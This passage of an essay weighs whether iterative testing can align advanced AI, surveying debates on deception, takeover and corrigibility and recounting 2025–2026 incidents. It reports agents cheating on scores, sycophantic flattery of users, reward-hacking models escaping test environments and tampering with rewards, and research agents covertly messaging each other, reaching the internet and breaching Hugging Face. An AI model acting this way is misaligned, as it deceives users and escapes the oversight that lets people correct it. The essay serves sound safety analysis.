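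Barak uses aviation to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. About one in 16 million commercial flights now has a fatal accident, but it took fifty years for deaths per distance travelled to fall by about 99%. He doesn't expect AI to have that long, and thinks it might go from the equivalent of a bicycle to a spaceship in a decade. Writing in early 2025, he expected AGI-level technical capability within two to four years. Aviation also has an obvious measure of success, whether the plane landed safely, while a general-purpose AI can go wrong in as many ways as people can.

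Barak doesn't believe that safety will come about automatically, even though customers will want it, because institutions are slow to act even when a fix is available. His example is MD5, an algorithm that produces digital fingerprints of files. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it by 1996, and practical attacks emerged in 2004, but many systems were still using it in 2020.

Slow institutions look more helpful in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, rather than to a separate species. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to adopt those products. In Narayanan's slides of the same title, the language model is the invention, a code editor that uses it is the product, and adoption starts with individuals making simple apps.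 Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in safety-critical fields adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators limit the pace. In a separate piece, they deny that crossing any capability threshold would produce sudden effects.

If they are right, a hospital that spends ten years moving an AI system from drafting letters to adjusting medication has ten years to find the system's faults. This is a good reason to expect time for correction wherever harm depends on customers giving a system more responsibility. It is a much weaker reason for confidence about what happens inside an AI company, which can adopt its own model the day it finishes training. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without any hospital or bank having to adopt anything. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes the related objection that even if AI's effects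 arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI is like earlier technologies.

These writers mean very different things by "gradual". Narayanan and Kapoor mean decades. OpenAI expects a transformation to begin within years, and Barak expects the technical capability within years but its economic effects significantly later. A method that needs ten years of observation fits Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast but may be useless under the others.

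### Learning before the first critical try

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RL from human feedback, argues for iteration while accepting much of the pessimists' case. He wrote *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe. Christiano agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he says Yudkowsky often confuses this last point with a different claim, that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that try.

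A jumper whose only parachute fails does not get a second attempt, but the manufacturer can test the design repeatedly beforehand with weighted dummies. Christiano's examples of similar tests for alignment include toy models of alignment failures, in which researchers produce a fault on a small scale and see which methods detect or remove it. Researchers can also measure their progress against standards for understanding a model's internals that they cannot yet meet and theoretical questions that they cannot yet answer.

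Christiano also expects later tests to be informative. Training selects for impressive work, so a system that hid its abilities would tend to lose out to one that used them. He argues that by the time an AI can design a devastating technology, people will have seen another AI do something slightly less impressive. Developers can also keep training systems as capability rises, so he doesn't expect them to have to carry alignment across one enormous gap in intelligence. He thinks animal breeding is a better analogy for training than natural selection is. People who bred humans for friendliness would quite likely get friendly humans across the present range of abilities, though the method might fail far beyond that range.

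Christiano is much less optimistic that anyone will use these opportunities. People usually settle technical disputes when a failure forces them to. He expects companies to be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so such a failure may come too late. He concludes that needing to get alignment right on the first critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a smaller effect on the scientific one. He also thinks that no existing plan is likely to work without major revision, and that it would be better to start with one that at least looked sound on paper.

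His distinction supports experiments but doesn't by itself support building a more capable model. The MIRI reply to OpenAI is strongest on this point. OpenAI says it treats safety as a science and learns from deployment rather than from theory alone. The reply argues that scientists can also use existing evidence, without building a superintelligence. The last 50,000 years of life on Earth are fairly good evidence that more intelligent creatures gain power over less intelligent ones. If an experiment might kill everyone, uncertainty about the result is a reason to wait. The reply compares OpenAI's position to a 1954 tobacco advertisement and a 1997 Mobil advertisement, both of which used scientific uncertainty to play down harm.

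That comparison is unfair, since the document discusses its own uncertainties at some length, but the main point stands. A developer could spend years studying toy models and the systems it already has. To justify building the next system on safety grounds, it would have to show that it needs to know something it can learn only from a stronger model, and that learning it is worth the risk. OpenAI's general argument for learning from deployment doesn't show this for any particular model.

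Barak questions whether there is a single critical threshold. He argues that the damage a misaligned system can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea's present arsenal might have let it rule the world two hundred years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Similarly, he thinks humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence as long as aligned ones had more resources. If he is right, more failures are survivable, and developers can keep finding and fixing them for longer.

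But his argument depends on the defending systems being aligned, and similar training may give them similar faults. Mowshowitz raises this kind of objection to OpenAI's plan to stack several layers of protection. A model that could get past one layer could probably get past most of the others, so he would count the four extra layers as perhaps one more chance to stop it.

### Help from the AI systems themselves

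Developers may also hope that AI will do much of the alignment work. OpenAI believes that greater intelligence can help align superintelligence, though it says this is "not yet proven". Its evidence includes work in which AI-written criticisms helped people notice flaws. MIRI points out in its reply that this work dates from 2022, a year before OpenAI announced that its current techniques would not scale to superintelligence.

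Whether AI systems can help solve alignment in time depends on which abilities they develop first. Christiano expects them to be useful for alignment research well before they are catastrophically dangerous, partly because checking an idea is usually much easier than coming up with it. The MIRI essay replies that nobody knows where the thresholds for usefulness and catastrophic danger are, or whether they are meaningfully different. Barak doesn't expect a useful gap between them. He thinks companies will already have deployed capable agents widely by the time an AI can do expert safety research by itself, and he doubts that there is one brilliant insight for it to find. He would prefer that developers devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power to safety all along.

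Christiano's own version of the argument is fairly modest. AI that speeds up alignment research will also speed up capabilities research, so it doesn't necessarily put safety researchers any further ahead. But his argument does counter the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become dangerous while alignment research made no progress.

### What the case depends on

The optimists' case doesn't need several of their premises. A developer can test its current models without LeCun's new design, and it doesn't need decades of slow adoption if it is willing to wait between models. The expectation that future systems will resemble current ones supports their case more, and so far it has been accurate enough to make research on today's models worthwhile.

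The case depends on dangerous failures appearing first in systems too weak to do irreparable harm. Christiano's argument that they will is stronger for abilities than for motives, because a system that hides its abilities scores badly in training, while one that hides its motives may score very well. He says that, beyond some level of capability, AI systems with a wide range of motives would behave well in training to preserve their influence. He thinks researchers can study this deception in systems that are not yet dangerous and, if they solve it, move on to the other problems. Much of the optimism therefore depends on solving one unusually difficult problem early.

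Working out alignment step by step also depends on people being prepared to stop when they see a warning. Airlines lose customers when planes crash, so their commercial interests largely align with passenger safety, but an AI company can sell a useful model that behaves well when observed, even if it misbehaves at other times.

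## When would the loop of testing and repair fail?

Few critics of iteration deny that it fixes the faults developers can see. They argue that the worst faults would be hard to see, or would appear only in a system too powerful for anyone to correct. They describe several ways this could happen, and a good reply to one often doesn't answer another.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe, *AGI Ruin* (2022), runs to dozens of points, but he traces nearly all of the danger to one of them. Set out as an argument, it goes roughly like this:

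1. Above some level of capability, a misaligned AI system could kill everyone, and would.
2. Developers can therefore train and correct a misaligned system only below that level.
3. Systems above the level differ from those below it in ways that can defeat methods that used to work.
4. Someone will run a system above the level, because computing power and knowledge of algorithms keep spreading, and a careful developer who builds only weak systems doesn't stop the others.
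5. So alignment has to hold the first time anyone runs such a system, in conditions where nobody could test it, and nobody can correct a bad enough mistake afterwards.

The argument challenges the second of the loop's five conditions, survival, but its strength depends mostly on whether the fourth, transfer, fails. If every lesson from weak systems held for strong ones, the first critical try would be another routine success. Yudkowsky thinks people would solve alignment within a century if they had unlimited retries. He also accepts that developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems, though Christiano complains that Yudkowsky often loses sight of this. Getting from the fifth line to "everyone will probably die" requires another premise, that people rarely get something this complicated right without a full rehearsal.

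Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide the future into a time before AI is able to kill everyone and a time after. Developers do all their testing in the first period, but the results have to hold in the second. They compare this to launching space probes, which engineers can test on the ground for years but can't bring back for repairs. Space agencies have lost many probes to faults they couldn't fix after launch.

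The most common reply is that there may be no single critical try. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He doesn't expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models take a lot of capital to build, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far progressed very smoothly. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, has cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%.

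The attack on Hugging Face fits this reply, since OpenAI could study the failure and test the next model for it. But Garriga-Alonso's reasons count mainly against a sudden takeover by one new model. Richard Juggins, who wrote *all technical alignment plans are steps in the dark*, thinks it more likely that many capable systems would gradually disempower people as people put them in charge of infrastructure and information, with no clear point of no return. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* guesses that even a smooth transition to fairly nice superintelligence would end with most biological humans dying, or dying out, some 10 to 80 years later. A process can become irreversible without any one step looking critical. In that case, people would have more chances to notice a mistake, but they would not know when to be most careful.

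### Sudden jumps and deadlines

Lessons may stop transferring if capability rises sharply between one test and the next. *AGI Ruin* argues that a sharp gain could break many of the assumptions behind a system's alignment at about the same time, using human evolution as its example. Yudkowsky says that contraception, unlike farming, broke the link between what people wanted and how many descendants they left. It arrived late, in a burst of technology that was very fast compared with natural selection, so someone who had watched people for the first 40,000 years would have had little warning. Such a jump breaks the fourth condition and also the fifth, time to learn.

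Quintin Pope's objections to the comparison with evolution apply here too. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, gives the more practical answer that developers can improve their safeguards "incrementally with our models". Developers do build many intermediate versions, which is decent evidence against a leap from today's models to superintelligence in one training run.

But a commenter under Wentworth's essay argued, and Wentworth accepted, that the real problem is the number of rounds available rather than speed. Iteration presumably finds a solution eventually, if there is one, but not necessarily within a given number of rounds. A very sudden takeoff allows no rounds, while a slow one allows some, though nobody gets to choose how many if developers are competing.

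If each round of testing and repair has a one in ten chance of solving the problem, the chance of solving it is 27% within three rounds, 65% within ten, and 96% within thirty. Gradual progress therefore helps a lot if it allows enough rounds. But these figures are too optimistic because, as the commenter added, the problem keeps changing as systems become more capable. A developer that needs ten rounds to fix one generation of models may get only two before it moves on to the next, where some of the work starts again.

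### Deception, and training that hides faults

Christiano worries that a system might behave well in training to preserve its influence. Such deception would break the first condition, visibility. *AGI Ruin* adds that some faults may not exist in any earlier form that could be detected. A system cannot seriously consider overpowering its developers until it has a real chance of doing so, just as a cashier who has only worked with an empty till has shown little about her honesty.

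Training can make hidden faults more common among the models that pass testing. Wentworth's example of a software dashboard showed how this happens when people reward whatever looks good to them. *AGI Ruin* makes the same point about detectors of bad reasoning inside a model. Training against such a detector produces some reasoning that is better and some that is only harder to detect.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer makes 100 models, ten of them have a dangerous motive, and a test catches nine of the ten. If the developer discards those nine, one of the remaining 91 models is dangerous, or about 1.1%. If it instead retrains the nine until they pass, and the retraining removes the motive half the time and only hides it the other half, all 100 models pass and on average 5.5 of them are dangerous. Every remaining model passes the test in both cases, but a model that passes is five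 times as likely to be dangerous in the second.

The same numbers support Wentworth's best critic, because retraining did cut the number of dangerous models from ten to 5.5. The critic argued in the comments that iteration can work to any degree, though Wentworth treated it as either working or failing, and that RL from human feedback might improve it enough to matter. Wentworth answered that companies will train away whatever faults their customers and engineers notice, whether or not alignment researchers work on it. He thought the extra research would very rarely make the difference.

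He also put the probability that relying on iteration fails for AGI "close to 1". His examples don't justify anything like that confidence. A misleading dashboard and leaded petrol are good evidence that loops of testing and repair can break, but very little evidence of how often this happens.

Anthropic has described a way to avoid some of the hiding. When an audit finds a sign of misalignment, the developers make a quick, approximate diagnosis, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, and try again. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment looks intractable. This is much better than retraining faulty models until they pass, because it is closer to discarding them. But it relies on good models being fairly common. If 90 of the 100 models had been dangerous, a test that caught nine in ten of those would have passed the other nine along with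 the ten good models, so just over half of the models that passed would have been good.

Developers don't know the true numbers for their own models, but they can estimate how often their tests miss a fault by deliberately creating models that have it. Christiano recommends these toy models of failure, which researchers call "model organisms" after the fruit flies and other easily studied species that biologists use. Researchers can also use them to learn how easily such faults arise. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, values them because they "give us a testing ground for iteration".

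This is the best available answer to deception, and *AGI Ruin* anticipated it. Yudkowsky says researchers would have to foresee every dangerous problem, reproduce it in the right form, and find fixes in the laboratory that also work outside it. He guesses that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would appear only after systems had begun to deceive people. That figure is weak because, lacking better information, he assumes that deception comes about halfway through the sequence of problems.

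His requirements are also stricter than necessary, because model organisms can be useful without meeting them all. If a test misses half the faults that researchers planted, its developer learns not to trust it, even if the researchers didn't think of every possible fault. The harder problem is that planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arose naturally, which would make the test look better than it is.

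### Questions nobody thought to ask

Testing can also miss a fault when nothing is trying to hide it. Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The generator works as promised, and he puts the plans online. The model would have told him that the design could easily be turned into a bomb if he had asked, but he had no reason to ask, and now anyone can make a thermonuclear weapon at home. The tests didn't reveal this danger because they were all about power generation.

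Weapons designers have made a mistake of this sort. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes the 1954 American thermonuclear test Castle Bravo, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the 6 its designers expected. More than a thousand people suffered serious radiation exposure, and the fallout killed an unknown number of them. Most of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was an isotope that the designers had expected to contribute very little to the explosion, so they saw no need to investigate it further.

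Wentworth argues that people who have an AI suggest the questions may still not know enough to judge its suggestions. He gives the example of a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder from dung, charcoal and sulphur, which looks to the lord like some sort of ritual. One AI adviser warns him that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ceremony lets the enemy see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell which is right, and hearing them debate wouldn't help much. He could test the powder by mixing a batch himself, but he'd be following a stranger's recipe for something that might explode.

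Hiring human experts raises a similar difficulty, because people outside a field struggle to tell which of its practitioners are good. Soares extends this to organisations in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He thinks it will be prohibitively difficult to build a bureaucracy that can reliably tell real solutions from fake ones until there is a mature science of AI.

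The best reply is that other people will ask different questions, which is also the reasoning behind iterative deployment. Wentworth designed the fusion story to defeat this reply by making publication of the plans the irreversible mistake. But a few hostile reviewers could have seen the plans before publication, and anyone paid to imagine misuse would surely have asked about bombs. The story is therefore a better argument for outside review than against testing. The lord's problem is more serious, because reviewers can't help him if they know no more chemistry than he does.

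### Goals that nobody can score

Trial and error works only if someone can recognise an error. Wentworth thinks the loop fails most fundamentally when nobody can, and he borrows an example from Christiano. Suppose an AI is meant to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Nobody can mark the AI right or wrong after each attempt. A system trained on whether Bob votes for Alice, which is easy to record, would learn to persuade him to do so, whether or not that was good for him. The engineer with the kettle could recognise a failure because she knew exactly what the switch was supposed to do. Without an agreed standard, developers cannot tell whether something has failed or whether they have repaired it, so the first and third conditions are not met.

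*AGI Ruin* offers a reason to think that abilities will improve more reliably than goals. A system with false beliefs about the world makes wrong predictions, so training corrects those beliefs. But nothing in the world provides a similar correction for a goal that scores well on every training example and would be disastrous elsewhere.

Developers are in a better position here than people expected in 2019, when leading researchers were debating whether AI could ever understand human values. Many advanced systems at the time learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, and it wasn't clear how to teach them what people care about. Language models learn from human writing, and Garriga-Alonso says that they now understand human values "fairly innately", so developers probably don't have to define everything they want from scratch. But a model that understands what Bob wants may still not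 act on it when persuading him scores better.

It's also unclear what Wentworth would do instead. A commenter pointed out that people who tried to write down human values formally would get them wrong in some situations, and would also have to discover those mistakes by trial and error.

### When the visible faults run out

A partial solution might be enough if the AI helped to complete it. This is the hope behind corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it. Christiano has suggested that a system which only roughly understood what its overseers wanted would still know that they wanted it to understand better, so it would help them improve it. It would also want to design successors that were more corrigible than itself. Researchers call this a basin of attraction, because a ball that lands anywhere in a basin rolls towards the bottom. Developers would therefore only need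 to get reasonably close.

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argues that the process would fix the faults developers can detect and then run out of visible failures to learn from. He imagines a shipbuilder who has to promise that a new kind of cargo ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but who can test it only on a lake. Early versions leak or handle badly when loaded, and she fixes these faults fairly easily, until the ship passes every test the lake allows. Most of the difficulty remains, because she now has to work out how the ocean differs from the lake. She estimates the worst stresses that waves could cause, tests each component for strength, and allows for salt, collisions and careless crews.

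Gillen thinks she would have had no hope of success if she had kept changing things until each leak stopped, without finding out why. He says AI developers are close to that position. The easiest way for them to remove a fault is to train against examples of it, which may be no better than fitting the kettle with a timer. His equivalent of the storm is an AI that has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself, and thought hard about why it does what it does. A person may for years keep a habit that pleases his parents, then drop it after thinking it over one afternoon. Gillen expects similar reflection to reveal unintended goals in AI systems. If he is right, repair fails first and causes transfer to fail.

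He accepts that better tools for inspecting models would improve the odds, but he expects the benefit to level off quickly as the obvious problems disappear. Reading a model's chain of thought is also limited, because a system can't write down a conflict in its goals that it hasn't discovered yet.

Readers raised good objections. One compared the process to taking the ship out for half an hour on a very calm day, studying the sensor readings, and going a little further next time. Another asked why an AI couldn't report problems while it was still discovering them. People who lose their religion, for instance, often do so in stages, with doubts along the way. Gillen granted that some changes would be gradual, such as an AI realising how little its overseer knows. But he thinks most would be more like noticing that you disapprove of a habit, which tends to happen all at once.

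This is probably the most important disagreement, because whether small steps would work depends on the answer. The strain on a ship's hull rises with the waves, so a cautious captain can turn back in time. But if an AI's motives change as abruptly as Gillen expects, going slowly gives much less warning. Nobody has direct evidence about systems that capable. Gillen bases his conclusion that this path is nearly certain to fail on a list of design flaws that every test would miss and his judgment of how plausible each one is. He concedes that this exercise could exaggerate the risk by rewarding people for inventing far-fetched flaws, though he also sees biases in the other direction.

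### What if alignment is easy?

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has drawn a scale of how hard alignment might be, with the steam engine at the easy end. Hubinger has said that alignment is at that end of the scale if developers only need to train away faults they can easily detect, and he doesn't expect developers to fail in that case.

Dickens (2026), in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, replies that steam engines took many attempts. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698 and eventually gave up on fixing its problems. In 1769, after four years of work, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot produced a steam-powered vehicle. He left out the brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and allegedly drove it into a wall. Dickens asks the reader to imagine building that vehicle in 1765, knowing that any serious mistake will be fatal. *How hard a problem is alignment*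 (2026) points out that early engines often exploded and killed people, and that engines and vehicles did not have a reasonable safety record until about 1900.

Dickens describes two ways that AI could kill everyone even if alignment is easy. A developer might align one model with methods that need small fixes to work on the next, but nobody makes those fixes because the new model is clever enough to get past the tests. Here both transfer and survival fail. Or a developer might know how to align its system but skip the work because a rival is close behind, which breaks the fifth condition. Dickens puts the chance of extinction from misalignment at 10% even if alignment is easy and its methods carry over to superintelligence, though he calls this figure off-the-cuff.

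One reader of *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* objected that a "steam-engine world" surely means one where nobody has to succeed on the first try. Developers will also train many smaller systems before a larger one of the same general design, whereas Cugnot went from pumps to a vehicle. And although a catastrophic new fault could appear at any step, that doesn't make one likely at the next step. These objections seriously weaken the claim in Dickens's full title that we likely still die. But he is right to separate how much work a problem takes from how many mistakes people can make while solving it. Brakes are not difficult to invent, and Cugnot or a successor could add them after the crash.

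### Making the problem more iterable

If tests on weak systems are a poor guide, developers could rely more on theory, as Soares thinks they will have to for at least some parts of the design. Juggins argues that theorists are in the same position as experimenters, because their ideas about superintelligence come from observing a world that doesn't contain any. So every technical plan, theoretical or empirical, works on a proxy for the real problem and depends on the results generalising. Newton's law of gravity shows how this can go wrong. It accounted very well for most of the planets but not quite for Mercury, so astronomers looked for an unseen planet to explain the difference. They never found one, because the error came from the law itself, which needed replacing close to the Sun, where gravity is strong.

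This is a reply to the optimists, because good results on current models are still results on a proxy. It is also a reply to Wentworth, because researchers who devised a solution for the cases where iteration fails couldn't know whether it worked before its first real test either. Juggins would rather make those cases rarer, until developers can test systems that are superhuman in some respect and people can survive the failures.

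Besides smaller steps, longer waits and stronger defences, Juggins proposes ways to make the lessons from one model more likely to hold for the next. For example, developers could check that their method of prediction works on past models, then write down what they expect to happen when a model gains a new ability. They would build up a record of how often they were right, as Fermi did each time he predicted where the pen would stop. Juggins also wants continuous measurement of how AI systems affect the world.

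His plan does much more for survival, transfer and time than for visibility. One reader suggested putting systems, while they are still weak enough to control, into simulations of the situations and options they would have if they were more powerful. Juggins thought this was worth trying but worried about how good models are getting at recognising simulations.

Juggins says that the only truly safe plan is not to build superintelligence at all, and he doesn't claim that small steps are safe. MIRI's *The Problem* calls for governments to halt development and says extinction is the default outcome if they don't. In the short run the two positions are closer than they sound, because Juggins's strict standard for training a new model could also mean a long wait. By his own account, nobody yet has a way to measure progress towards aligning a superintelligence.

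## What have testing and release caught, and what have they missed?

The systems that worry Yudkowsky and Gillen don't exist yet, so nobody can test their arguments directly. But developers have been testing and repairing weaker models for years, and in 2025 and 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published fairly frank accounts of what went wrong. The companies chose what to disclose, and outsiders have checked only parts of it, but the accounts still give a reasonable idea of which of the loop's five conditions hold today, and for which kinds of fault.

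### Faults that come with a test

The loop works best when someone has already found a way to measure the fault. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) handed nearly all of the loop to AI agents. Each team had five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and was asked to reduce one alignment failure in a small model whose weights are public. The ten failures included deception, reward hacking, sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusal to do something harmful).

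An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and got back a score. The agent could repeat this with other methods for up to 48 hours. It could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method didn't count if it made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

The scoring made it hard to pass by fitting a timer instead of widening the channel. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, on which a perfect model scores 1. For each benchmark the researchers worked out how much of the gap to perfection the training had closed:

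share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If an agent closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero. The researchers also held out one benchmark for each failure and never told the agents it existed.

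On that hidden benchmark, the agents' top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The methods the researchers chose for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always helped in simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke the failure. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise. These are good results, but the methods reduced the failures without eliminating them. In a side experiment on sycophancy, the full set-up closed less than a third of the gap.

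Twenty-eight human researchers, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues say, because each person submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result may be better evidence that iteration works than that AI agents are talented researchers. The agents did equally well whether or not they started from a human idea, but they seemed to do worse when they could not read one another's results.

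In the most interesting test of transfer, a weaker model worked on a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received some of its alignment training, but not most of it. After more than 50 attempts, Sonnet's best solution used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures. The version Anthropic released, after full alignment training, scored 72%.

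In all of these tests, a method transferred, and someone then had to apply it to the new model. The researchers didn't check whether a repaired model stays repaired after long RL training on other tasks, which developers would often do next. Anthropic adds that some failures are so rare or so new that no benchmark exists for them. In those cases, agents and people have no score to improve.

Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. An automated programme could therefore produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving the developer wrongly confident. Even on tasks with clear scores, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score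 by chance. None of this cheating reached the reported results, but the count includes only cheating that the monitor recognised.

### A fault that the users noticed

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this behaviour got past the company's checks before release.

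The company had run automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, along with safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff had talked to the model, and a small share of users had tried it in a comparison with the old version. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. But no test required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

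Some staff testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed a few people's impressions against the update's good numbers and released it, a decision it later called wrong. The numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the users who approved of the update were the people it was flattering.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

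Iterative deployment worked about as well as it can here. Millions of people could see the fault, most of the harm was limited, and the company had the previous version ready. The company also made changes for future releases. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely.

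OpenAI responded quickly by undoing the update, but explaining the fault was harder. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Boeing's changes to the 737 MAX had similarly combined to cause a problem.

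### Training by popularity

OpenAI deliberately added users' ratings to GPT-4o's training. But *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains that users can shape the next model even if nobody decides to let them. People post some of the answers they like online, and developers then train the next model on text from the web, including those answers. For example, GPT-3.5 learned from web pages that included text people had made with GPT-3.

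The authors prove that this selection is a form of RL. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest RL algorithms, a model gives an answer y to a prompt x and receives a reward R. Training then moves the model's weights in the direction

R × ∇ log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer, and ∇ log p(y | x) is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. Now let R be 1 if somebody keeps the answer and 0 if they throw it away. The discarded answers drop out of the sum. Each answer that remains pushes the weights towards ∇ log p(y | x), which is the same push the model would get from ordinary training to imitate it. Imitating the answers that people kept is therefore RL with a reward that nobody wrote down. A second proof covers the more realistic case where some of the answers come from earlier models.

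A small preference can build up quickly this way. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering, people post the flattering ones twice as often as the frank ones, and each new model reproduces the mixture posted online. The flattering share rises to 67% in the first new model, 80% in the second, and 89% in the third.

Corrêa and colleagues tested the mechanism on a small model, Qwen3 4B, with three kinds of planning puzzle: stacking blocks, directing Mars rovers, and pushing boxes around a maze. A program checked 1,000 solutions for each kind of puzzle, and the researchers trained the next generation of the model on the correct ones. After five generations, the models solved about three times as many puzzles of two kinds and five times as many of the third. They also found longer plans. In the block puzzles, the original model's solutions mostly had 20 steps or fewer, while the fifth generation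 found many with up to 35.

So selection alone can change a model a great deal. But these models learned from a checker that made no mistakes about which plans were correct, and the researchers trained and tested them on the same puzzles. Real users are less consistent, and their posts are only part of an enormous collection of text that developers filter. The experiment doesn't show that any released model has become worse in this way.

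Learning from release is harder because releasing a model also changes the material from which developers will make its successors, and the reward implicit in people's choices may conflict with the one that safety training applies. Fermi, by contrast, could take as many readings as he liked, because a neutron counter has almost no effect on the reactor it measures.

### Faults that training rewards

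Developers can sometimes catch a fault while the model is still learning it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff noticed in February 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had begun, during reinforcement learning, to write notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and to add excessive disclaimers to satisfy a reward for honesty. They went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier, changed the training tasks responsible, and resumed training. Anthropic had described this kind of rewinding as its policy.

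It worked because someone was looking and because losing three days of training was tolerable. By the spring, Anthropic was producing new training tasks faster than its staff could check them. In April it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for reward hacking and other defects, and put each one back only after someone had fixed it. The repair was incomplete because human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms and the detectors had missed other flawed tasks.

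To find out what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks it knew were hackable. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward, and gave advice on biological weapons to score well with a grader. The same model before this training did nothing as bad, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's reward-hacking model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

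These results suggest that cheating on ordinary tasks can generalise to much worse behaviour, and that removing opportunities to cheat is worth a lot of effort. They don't show how much harm a few overlooked flaws would cause, because they come from 80 hackable tasks, which is a very large number.

Anthropic also had a partial repair that it decided not to use. It trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5. The first version's training included some impossible tasks, which the model could earn a reward on only by accepting that it couldn't complete them and stopping. Staff worried that these tasks were making the model lazy, and Anthropic trained the second version without them. The second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it.

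The company now considers the removal a mistake. It later compared the released Mythos 5 with a version trained on more alignment tasks. Both continued from the same midpoint in training. It scored the models from 1 (best) to 10 on biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The average score was 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the version with more alignment tasks.

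The decision resembles the one about GPT-4o. In both cases the developer had weak evidence of a problem and strong evidence that people liked the new version, and acted on the latter. The alignment tests on Mythos 5 showed a difference in the right direction but were too noisy to rely on. Running them many more times might have shown Anthropic whether the difference was real, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test to repeat.

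### Nine weeks of warnings

The Hugging Face incident began in May 2026, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release, and the agents were meant to work separately and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message from one agent to the others to 12 May, and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. An internal team observed both behaviours late that month.

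On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about the agents' message board. The staff on duty decided the evaluation didn't have to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A week later the agents' activity took down an internal service. Security staff closed a known weakness, withdrew exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, which also happened to wipe the message board. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another.

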